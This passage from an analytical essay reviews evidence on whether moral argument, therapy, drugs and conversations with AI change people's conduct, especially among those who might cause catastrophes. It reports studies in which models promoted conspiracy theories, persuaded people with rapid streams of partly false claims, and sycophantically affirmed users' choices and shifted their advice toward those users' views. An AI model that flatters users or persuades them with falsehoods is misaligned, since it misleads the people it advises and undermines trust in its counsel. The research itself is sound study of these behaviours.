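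These conversations may be most useful long before anyone plans an attack. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that false theories about 5G phone masts and the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in 2020, and describes newer experiments in which chatbots countered theories that were still emerging. If false beliefs gradually lead some people to violence, correcting those beliefs early could reduce the number who become violent. It would do little about people whose violence doesn't depend on a factual mistake.

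Conversation can also push people the other way. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. So talking with a model can reach people, but someone looking for encouragement could get it from a model without such limits.

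### Leaders with malevolent traits

Althaus and Baumann focus mainly on powerful people with unusually high levels of four traits. These are Machiavellianism (manipulating others without regard for morality), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in others' pain). They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao had such traits, and that leaders like them make war, reckless gambles and permanent tyranny more likely. They admit the evidence for these links is fairly weak, partly because historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm.

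Making one malevolent leader more moral could prevent enormous suffering. Smaller differences in character may matter too, since one study cited by Althaus and Baumann found that US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. But there is no established treatment for malevolence, and malevolent traits seem fairly stable throughout life.

The selection problem is worst with malevolent people. Psychiatrists and prison researchers mostly see those who are impulsive enough to get caught. Those with good self-control have no reason to see a therapist, and the most dangerous know it's important to appear kind. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless servants of the people. A leader like this might eagerly use a moral adviser to learn what a compassionate person would say.

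Althaus and Baumann therefore put more hope in keeping malevolent people out of power than in curing them. They would like tests that a clever liar can't beat, perhaps based on interviews with former colleagues or on brain responses to other people's pain. Such tests would make mistakes. If one candidate in 100 is malevolent, and a test detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others, only about 15% of the people it flags will be malevolent. A government could also use such a test to discredit its opponents. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours rates the problem as possibly among the most important for the long-term future, but knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it than on its top priorities.

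The later essay on fanaticism shifts the emphasis from personality to ideology. Beliefs are easier to change than traits, but Althaus and Baumann suspect that malevolent people are drawn to dangerous ideologies more often than the ideologies make people malevolent. If so, a leader who lost faith in one doctrine could find another that justified the same cruelty. Officials and officers around the leader are better candidates for moral persuasion, since many of them are ordinary people who went along out of ambition or fear.

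### Scientists and AI developers

People who build dangerous technology are usually neither cruel nor fanatical. But one insider's change of heart can achieve very little if somebody else takes over the work. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in late 1944, when it had become clear that Germany would not have a bomb, but hardly any of his colleagues followed, and they finished the bomb without him. A change of heart can achieve a lot if the insider reveals secret information. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet laboratory working on plague, defected to Britain and revealed a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted to in 1992.

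AI companies now face a public argument about the same choice. In October 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, appealed to their staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admits there that he long played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when ChatGPT appeared and he realised how far the technology had come.

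Bengio's account suggests that insiders mostly need to be honest about their own reasons, and a Socratic assistant could help with that. It might ask an engineer what evidence would persuade them to leave, write down the answer, and bring it up again a year later. But good arguments from people he respected had not been enough for Bengio. And if an employee consulted their own company's chatbot, the company would have an interest in the answer.

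In *Does moral philosophy work?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) proposes, half in jest, an experiment to test whether moral argument can move such people. He would pay a couple of hundred randomly chosen employees of OpenAI or Anthropic to read a book. Half would get Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, about an official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and whom Arendt portrayed as frighteningly ordinary. The other half would get a philosophy book that Häggström considers inconsequential or silly. After about six months, he would count how many in each group had resigned and publicly denounced their work. He makes the proposal partly because studies of ethics professors mostly find that they behave no better than other people.

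The experiment in the joke has a good design. The researchers would choose the participants, which avoids comparing people who seek out moral philosophy with people who don't, and they would measure a personal sacrifice instead of an opinion. An AI adviser could easily replace the book. But 200 people are too few to detect anything but a large effect. With 100 in each group and no such resignations in the comparison group, about six of Arendt's readers would have to quit for the difference to be statistically significant. The payment would not completely solve the selection problem either, since the most committed employees could decline it.

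People also disagree about whether resigning is right. Bengio accepts that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but concludes that those who truly prioritise safety should leave. He runs a non-profit AI laboratory and is asking them to join it. But if only the most worried people leave, the companies keep their least worried staff. A trial that counted only resignations would miss an engineer who stayed and refused to approve an unsafe release.

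Some insiders have already acted. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes leaving for an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton had worked on safety, so he already took the danger seriously. He blames competition for pushing every leading company to invest too little in safety, and one person's resignation does not change that. Bengio quotes another former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, who said that colleagues stayed because they believed the race would continue whatever they did. Such people may already agree that the race is wrong. They need a reason to believe that acting would make a difference, and it would help if many of them could commit to act together.

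### Voters and the wider public

The public is the easiest group to reach, because a large share of it already uses AI and most people have no murderous aims that would make them resist moral change. Such change would work mostly through elections, laws and what the public will tolerate, so not everyone would have to change.

Kindness alone may not help voters reject dangerous leaders. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Winston Churchill saw that mistake but thought he could trust Stalin. Shaw, Sartre and many other intellectuals praised dictators. As Althaus and Baumann point out, people readily see their opponents as wicked and overlook the misdeeds of their own side, and some voters seem to like a ruthless "strong man". Voters who became more devoted to their own community might like such a leader even more.

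Such voters lack the habit of judging both sides by one standard, and a questioning adviser is well suited to teaching it. If someone excused a candidate for threatening judges, the adviser could ask whether they would accept the same threat from the other party. It wouldn't have to favour any candidate, and it would work on a person's reasoning more than on their sympathies. People could avoid the question, but in a close election it might be enough if a few per cent answered it.

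Voters can't remove a dictator who has stopped holding fair elections. A change in public morals could still matter, because dictators depend on people to inform on their neighbours, censor the news and fire on crowds. But a person who refuses alone is usually punished and replaced. Citizens would need to know that many others would refuse too, and a government that controlled the country's chatbots could stop them from finding out.

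## What changes moral behaviour without AI

An AI adviser that reaches the right people still has to change what they do. Teachers, therapists and pharmacologists were trying to change people's behaviour long before chatbots existed. Most evaluations of their work measured only opinions, because questionnaires are cheap. The few that measured conduct months or years later give the best idea of what conversations with an AI might achieve.

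### Do ethics professors behave better?

Professors of ethics have spent more time on moral argument than almost anyone. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 of them with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments on matters such as voting, giving to charity and keeping in touch with their mothers. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views. For example, 60% thought it morally bad to eat beef and pork regularly, against 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But the groups did not differ detectably in whether they had eaten meat at their last evening meal. An early draft of the study, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), found no issue on which the ethicists behaved significantly better.

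The researchers also sent e-mails that appeared to come from students. According to BioEdge (2025), ethicists answered 62% of them and non-philosophers 58%, which is not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' e-mails answered about 64% of these, which is a reason to be careful with any study that relies on what people say they did.

Other comparisons had the same result. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) lists several, including stealing library books and joining the Nazi party in the 1930s. Joining the Nazi party is the most relevant to catastrophic risk because it concerns taking part in a catastrophe. A later survey of 417 German-speaking professors, described in Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019), again found no general advantage for ethicists,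 although they reported eating less meat.

None of these comparisons is an experiment. Ethics may attract people who would otherwise have behaved worse than average, or the professors may have changed as students and then stopped changing. The comparisons make it unlikely that moral argument has a large effect on everything a person does, but they can't rule out a small effect or one limited to a particular subject.

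### Why people don't do what they say they should

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. Of about 250 hotels and restaurants, only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses, and more than 90% of those that answered said they would not accept Chinese guests. The comparison is imperfect, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, but it became the classic example of the attitude-behaviour gap.

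The gap between stated attitudes and behaviour has several causes. A general attitude is a poor guide to a particular decision, so someone may sincerely oppose cruelty to animals and still buy a cheap burger when hungry. Acting on an opinion may mean giving up money, friends or a job, which stating it does not. Much behaviour is habit, and the opinion doesn't come to mind at the right moment. People also copy those around them, which may be why ethicists eat much the same as their colleagues. Finally, some people never held the attitude they reported.

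In 2006, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour by only 0.36. Many of these experiments concerned health, where people benefit from following through themselves. Moral behaviour mostly benefits others, so changing moral intentions may change behaviour even less.

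### Ethics classes and appeals for charity

The best evidence that argument can affect conduct comes from a study of students' food purchases. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a film. The other did the same with an article on charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

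Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect, while his co-authors, who taught the subject and believed in it, had predicted one. The reduction in meat eating lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students eating slightly less meat, and hardly anyone became a vegetarian. But assignment to the groups was not fully random, and vegetarians led all the discussions of meat. The researchers also gave students a voucher for a free meal, and 18 people in each group, about 10%, used it to buy something without meat. Only a third of the students used the voucher, so this test could easily have missed a small effect.

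The same team repeated the study with 730 students and discussion leaders of varied diets. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases and did not change in a comparison group, though this time they had receipts from only 113 of the students they had taught. They also describe an experiment by the economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues, in which 215 students heard either about the climate and health effects of meat or about inequality. Meat purchases in the first group fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly the old level by the end of the year. But a three-year follow-up that Jalil's team published in 2023 found no sign that the effect had faded. The longer record deserves more weight, but it comes from a single college.

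It is less clear whether the students changed what they bought for lunch because their moral opinions had changed. In the 2020 study, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Yet the correlation between this opinion and a student's purchases was only −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. Disgust, a concrete plan or the example of a likeable vegetarian teacher may have caused much of the change. Students probably influenced each other too. In the repeat study, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did so was 5% in one discussion group and 79% in another. One teacher said that a student had stood up and announced the pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

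Arguments for charity have had weaker effects. The students who read that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of saving lives were slightly less inclined to give up luxuries than those who had read about meat. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman later held a contest to find the argument that would persuade online participants to donate the most from a possible $10 bonus. The winning argument, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, raised the average promised donation from $2.58 to $3.98. Only one participant in ten received the bonus, so actual donations rose by an average of about 14 cents per participant. In separate experiments by Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and the philosopher Joshua May, philosophical arguments raised donations less reliably than a story about a child whom donations had helped.

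### Eight weeks of practice in Liberia

The strongest evidence of lasting change in costly behaviour comes from a trial in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan recruited 999 men there who lived partly by theft, robbery and drug dealing. A public lottery gave half of them eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice their automatic thoughts and practise reacting differently. A second lottery gave half of all the men $200 to spend as they liked. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) followed up most of the surviving men a decade later.

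The therapy was much more intensive than an ethics class. Groups of 20 met three times a week for three or four hours, for a total of 72 to 96 hours. Most of the facilitators were former fighters or criminals. The men acted out confrontations, did homework that exposed them to real situations, and came back to discuss it. The table gives the fall in an index of antisocial behaviour, compared with men who received neither therapy nor the grant.

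| | After a month | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 0.25 standard deviations | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Cash | 0.08 | a rise of 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only therapy combined with cash had a clear effect at every stage. The ten-year result for therapy alone narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the apparent recovery of its effect after the first year could be chance. Still, after ten years, the men who had received neither therapy nor cash reported 1.8 thefts and robberies a fortnight, while both groups that had received therapy reported about half as many. Almost all of the 30 researchers who predicted the results expected therapy alone to have no effect by then.

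The improvement was concentrated in the quarter of men who had been the most violent and criminal at the start. Their antisocial behaviour fell by 0.91 standard deviations with therapy and 1.25 with therapy and cash, while the other three-quarters barely changed. As noted earlier, a small average improvement reduces extreme behaviour only if extreme people change as much as everyone else, and in Monrovia they changed more.

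All these results come from self-reports. To check them, a Liberian researcher spent several days with each of 240 men after the one-year survey, winning their trust and watching what they did. The researcher's conclusions matched the men's answers about 80% of the time, and treated men did not seem to hide more than untreated men. Nobody repeated the check after ten years. The treatments didn't reduce deaths. About a quarter of the deaths were violent, and in most of those, mobs killed men they suspected of theft.

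Most of the small businesses that the men started with the cash failed within a year, and their incomes fell back to where they would have been without it. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the cash helped instead by giving the men time to practise. A man who could pay for food and decent clothes for a few months could go on behaving like an ordinary citizen until it became a habit. The study wasn't designed to test this explanation, but it fits the pattern of results.

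The men's values apparently did not change. The therapy encouraged them to see themselves as members of normal society and to disapprove of crime, but the researchers found no effect on their measures of either. Patience improved, including in games played for real money, and self-control improved to a lesser extent. By Persson and Savulescu's strict definition, this may not count as moral enhancement, even though it reduced theft. The distinction matters for misuse risk, because patience and self-control make an impulsive robber less dangerous but could help someone who is carefully planning a massacre.

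Similar programmes have had more mixed results. Blattman and colleagues describe a trial of Becoming a Man, a course of group sessions for nearly 5,000 teenagers in Chicago. Arrests fell by about half during the programme, but the effect shrank soon afterwards. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of an 18-month job combined with therapy among 2,456 Chicago men at very high risk of shooting someone or being shot. The main outcome combined being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence (UChicago Crime Lab, 2025). It had not changed significantly after 20 months.

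One subgroup in that trial did much better. Among men whom local outreach workers had recommended, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%. The researchers had planned to examine this group, so the result is less likely to be due to chance, but another trial would have to confirm it. The result suggests that choosing whom to help may matter as much as the help they receive.

### Prejudice and the trouble with small studies

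Far more researchers have tried to reduce prejudice than crime. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 randomised experiments from 2007 to 2019 and found an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), that would move someone's feelings towards Black people from 40 to about 48. But the effect was 0.61 in the smallest fifth of studies and only 0.19 in the largest fifth, which would move the same person from 40 to 44.

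This pattern is a typical sign of publication bias, in which journals publish striking results and other results go unpublished. Suppose a treatment's true effect is 0.2 and many teams test it with 30 people per group. With groups that small, a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is above about 0.5. Around one team in eight will get such a result by luck, and if only those teams publish, readers will think the treatment is at least two and a half times as strong as it is. A team would need almost 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the real effect.

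The experiments also provide little evidence about behaviour. Only 7% of the outcomes that Paluck and colleagues examined were behavioural, and 76% of the studies tested brief, inexpensive treatments whose long-term effects are unknown. In a newer review, *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, Wood et al. (2025) conclude that challenging people about a prejudiced remark makes them stereotype less and intend to avoid such remarks, but doesn't change the beliefs they report. This review has the same limits, because most of its evidence comes from measurements taken immediately afterwards, in laboratories or online.

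Bringing people from different groups together has better support. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) combined 61 experiments with more than 30,000 people and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. The average was only 0.15 in experiments with plans registered in advance, which makes disappointing results harder to hide. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) found an effect of about 0.1 in 41 registered experiments, some of them online. Of the 209 outcomes in Clochard's review, 25 were actions in everyday life, such as choosing a roommate, and 44 were measured more than a month after the contact ended.

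So the effect is probably real but small. In the earlier bell-curve example, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations removed 58% of the people beyond the danger line. A shift of 0.1 would remove about 35%, which would still be valuable. But this estimate holds only if warmer answers on a questionnaire reflect a lasting change in people who might kill.

Contact between groups can also change conduct without changing attitudes. The political scientist Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian footballers in northern Iraq, whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes, to all-Christian teams or to teams with Muslim players. Months later, those from mixed teams were more likely to train with Muslims, but they were not clearly more willing to mix with Muslims elsewhere, and their general attitudes had hardly changed. Better conduct in one setting is useful for preventing violence between neighbours,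 but it offers less protection against someone who would attack strangers.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

The case for moral bioenhancement relies heavily on experiments with drugs that affect the brain. In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that strengthens the effects of serotonin. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several in hypothetical cases. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a bargaining game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. The drug seemed to make people more reluctant to harm anyone, including someone who had treated them badly. That reluctance would be welcome in someone planning revenge, but less so in someone deciding whether to stand up to a dictator.

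Crockett's team later measured choices with real consequences. Volunteers on a placebo gave up about 44 pence for each electric shock they spared a stranger, while those on citalopram gave up about 73 pence. But citalopram also raised the amount volunteers would pay to spare themselves a shock, from about 35 to 60 pence, so it may have made pain seem worse in general. The effect followed a single dose, and nobody knows whether months of treatment would make people kinder outside the laboratory.

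Research on oxytocin shows how badly small experiments can mislead. In a 2005 study, 29 men inhaled the hormone and 29 inhaled a placebo before deciding how much money to entrust to a stranger. In the oxytocin group, 45% handed over the maximum, compared with 21% of the placebo group. Later attempts to repeat this mostly failed, and in 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published a test with 677 men in which oxytocin did not increase trust overall.

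Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging for people with particular disorders. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues followed more than 25,000 Swedes with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and found that men's crime rate was about a third lower while they were taking medication. The study compared the same people on and off medication, so fixed differences in character or upbringing can't explain the result, although it wasn't a randomised trial. The benefit seems to last only as long as people take the drug.

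In ReINVEST, a randomised trial in Australia, more than 600 men with a history of impulsive violence received either the antidepressant sertraline or a placebo. Sertraline did not clearly reduce violent offending overall, but men on it committed fewer domestic violence offences. Domestic violence was not the main outcome, so another trial should test that result before anyone relies on it. Olivia Choy and colleagues tested brain stimulation in a trial with 81 healthy adults, passing a weak electric current through the front of the brain in some of them. A day later, those who had received the current said they would be less likely to commit assaults in imagined situations. This is weak evidence about real assaults, because people often fail to do what they say they would.

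### What an AI system could supply

The therapy in Liberia is the only one of these interventions with good evidence of a ten-year effect on behaviour that took sacrifice to give up. Medication can work in suitable patients for as long as they take it. Short lessons worked best on students' choice of lunch, which they make almost every day and with an alternative on the same menu. Across role-plays, a football season and classes, the more convincing changes in conduct were in specific situations that people faced repeatedly. Money, work or new companions often made the new behaviour easier to keep up. Deradicalisation programmes also gave extremists jobs and family support along with the arguments.

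Decisions that could cause a catastrophe, such as whether to release a virus, are usually rare. A person may face one only once, so they can't form a habit of refusing. But smaller decisions often come first, such as whether to report a colleague who ignores safety rules or object to a questionable order, and people can rehearse those. An AI system could play an impatient superior, let an officer practise several ways of refusing, and return to the subject after the officer has a real argument at work. It could also help people turn a vague intention into a plan for what to do at a particular moment.

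The therapy in Liberia cost about $189 per man, and Blattman and colleagues suggest that occasional "booster" sessions could reinforce it more cheaply than cash. An AI assistant that people already use could offer such sessions cheaply for years. It could also direct them to a job or a local group, but it couldn't pay their rent, and it would lack the authority of a facilitator who had given up crime himself.

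Persistence may be harder to reproduce with an AI adviser, because people can close it when they lose interest. In Liberia, two-thirds of the men attended most of the sessions, and the facilitators visited them at home or at work on the days between.

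## Whether conversations with AI change what people do

An AI system can't visit its users at home, as the facilitators in Monrovia did, so it has to influence them mostly through conversation. Conversations with AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, but the experiments that found this measured opinions. In 2026 several teams also measured actions, using real signatures and real money. Some found large effects and one found none, probably because they gave the AI different instructions.

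### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Most participants talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to persuade them to sign a particular petition without revealing this aim. A control group talked with a model about something neutral, such as recycling. The petitions were real and covered subjects including nuclear war, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To count as signing, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the campaign.

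The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used newer models and instructions aimed more directly at action. Some of the increase may come from the request itself, since the model that talked about recycling never asked anyone to sign. Giving a campaign one's name and address is easy, but it is a real action and goes further than ticking a box on a questionnaire.

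The first experiment also let people give away part of a bonus of 50 pence to £4. The conversations increased donations to the organisation behind the petition by 8 pence on average, or about 5% of the bonus. People also clicked a screen slightly more often to raise money for the organisation, but that result depended on the petition about child poverty.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between a type of conversation's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few types of conversation to compare, this is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. The true correlation in the first experiment could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

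Better evidence comes from instructing the model to supply facts about the issue. In the first experiment, this raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but raised signing by about as much as they did (12 points against 13). In the second, supplying facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for winning signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose freely among all the other strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

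The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already supported it. For example, someone who has feared nuclear war for years may sign without changing their mind, while someone who thinks nuclear weapons keep the peace may become less sure of it and still not sign.

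Persson and Savulescu complain that people often know what they should do and don't do it. These experiments suggest that an AI system can help people act on what they know, at least when the act takes only two minutes. It might get citizens who already favour arms control or stricter laboratory security to campaign for them. It seems much less likely to restrain someone who has no sympathy for the victims. The same technique might also help an extremist movement, since its passive sympathisers would be the easiest people to move to action.

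### Debaters and canvassers

A skilled human might have done just as well in a seven-minute conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

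The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts. They included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

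| Persuader | Change in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some talked with one of eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Others talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

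The canvassers also asked for donations, so asking alone can't explain the gap of almost 15 pence. But typing may have put them at a disadvantage, because canvassers usually work face to face, where a smile or an awkward silence can help them. People were also giving away a bonus they had just received, which is easier to part with than money they were counting on.

AI has a smaller advantage when it only writes an appeal and can't reply to readers. In each of two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), about 650 Americans saw six short social media posts for cancer charities, half written by GPT-4.5 and half by people. Participants then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. In the first experiment, the average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for posts by writers trained in behavioural science.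 In the second, it received 13.3%, compared with 10.5% for posts by members of the public competing for a prize.

These differences amount to less than a third of a cent per post. Everyone saw both kinds of appeal, so the experiments compare writers but can't show whether either kind made people more generous. Because the six charities competed for the same ten cents, some of the money given in response to the AI posts may otherwise have gone to the others.

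AI seems to persuade people more when they can reply to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed political opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

### The number of claims

In the contest with debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters still did about four points worse than the unrestricted AI, but exactly as well as the restricted one.

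The researchers think the AI did better mainly because it made more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims helped persuade people too. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

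The number of claims can't fully explain persuasion, though. The restricted AI made 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made between four and five, yet the AI wasn't more persuasive. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because shorter and slower messages also made the conversation less enjoyable. It isn't clear why more claims would persuade more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

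Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, and nobody can check facts at that rate. Landes and colleagues' ideal adviser directs people to evidence they can check themselves, but people have to take a rapid stream of statistics on trust. A moral adviser that persuades people this way may change their opinions without leaving them able to defend the new ones the next day.

However, in an experiment described in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI systems, people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This is compatible with the results on false claims, because readers can often recognise a bad argument without outside knowledge but need it to spot a made-up number.

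### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same proposals five to ten months after the conversation (median ten). Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

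The effect on giving also faded. About four and a half months after the conversation, the people from the Save the Children experiment received another £1 and decided again how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers now had a detectable effect. The AI's advantage over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (uncertainty range −2.2 to 5.0). Most of the advantage had therefore disappeared, though up to about a third of it could have remained undetected.

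Most of the effect on opinions probably fades within weeks, while a small remainder lasts much longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of the effect was left after one month. If the effect had faded at a constant rate from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, more than 80% would have been left after the first month. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments.

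How much this matters depends on when the conversation takes place. If an air force officer asks for advice an hour before carrying out an order, the effect only has to last an hour. It would have to last far longer than these effects did to influence a student who talks with an AI about the ethics of dangerous research and becomes a virologist ten years later. The therapy in Liberia changed behaviour for ten years, but it involved at least 72 hours of sessions, while these conversations took less than 15 minutes.

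### Advice that changed nothing

The experiments described so far gave the AI a goal. In ordinary use, people ask an assistant what it thinks, and it has no instructions to make them more generous. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions much closer to ordinary use with 572 participants, about 150 of whom acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how they would divide the money with the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. ChatGPT's instructions explained the decision and asked it to stay on the subject.

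People who had talked with the AI gave £25.8 on average, compared with £28.3 for those who had talked with another person and £30.4 for those who received no advice. None of these differences is statistically significant.

This null result is more informative than the many that come from studies too small to detect an effect. The margin of error for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less given to about £1 more, so if the conversations made people more generous at all, the increase was probably no more than about 1% of the prize. By comparison, the AI that competed with the canvassers increased giving by 21% of the bonus.

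The participants nevertheless rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. High ratings therefore appear to be poor evidence that advice has changed anyone's conduct, and a company that judged a moral adviser by user satisfaction could easily overestimate the adviser's effect.

Maier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the AI's recommendations. When they gave the model the decision by itself, it allocated the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it named an amount, it suggested donating about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Its recommendations had moved towards users' views. It affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone.

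This is an example of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and reassure its user regardless of the merits. When a person says they are thinking of giving £20, the model tells them this is a thoughtful choice, and they give £20. Sycophancy also means that developers can't learn how a model will advise people just by asking it moral questions. Testing this model on its own would have suggested that it would advise people to give very generously.

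The result seems to conflict with a British trial from the year before. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of participants who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they had followed its advice. But people can follow advice that doesn't change what they do. Someone who was already going to leave their job can truthfully say they followed advice to leave. To find out whether the advice made a difference, researchers have to compare what people did after receiving it with what similar people did without it.

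### Persuading and advising

The AI that persuaded people and the AI that advised them differed most obviously in their instructions. Instructions may have mattered even among the persuaders. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, where the main task was to get signatures, donations rose by only 5% of the bonus. When the task was to get donations for Save the Children, they rose by 21%. The charities, models and bonuses also differed, so the instructions may not explain the gap, but it fits the idea that an AI system mostly changes the behaviour it is instructed to change.

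The size of the stakes is another possible explanation, because giving away £50 is harder than giving away 50 pence. That explanation is weakened by the fact that the £97 was a lottery prize that almost nobody would receive. With one prize among the roughly 420 people who made the decision, each person's chance would have been worth about 23 pence, though people may still have decided as if the £97 were already theirs. The petition experiments offer a little more evidence, because the bonus varied. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, the conversations increased donations by 12 pence, or about 4% of the average bonus. That is close to the overall figure, so stakes made little difference within that narrow range.

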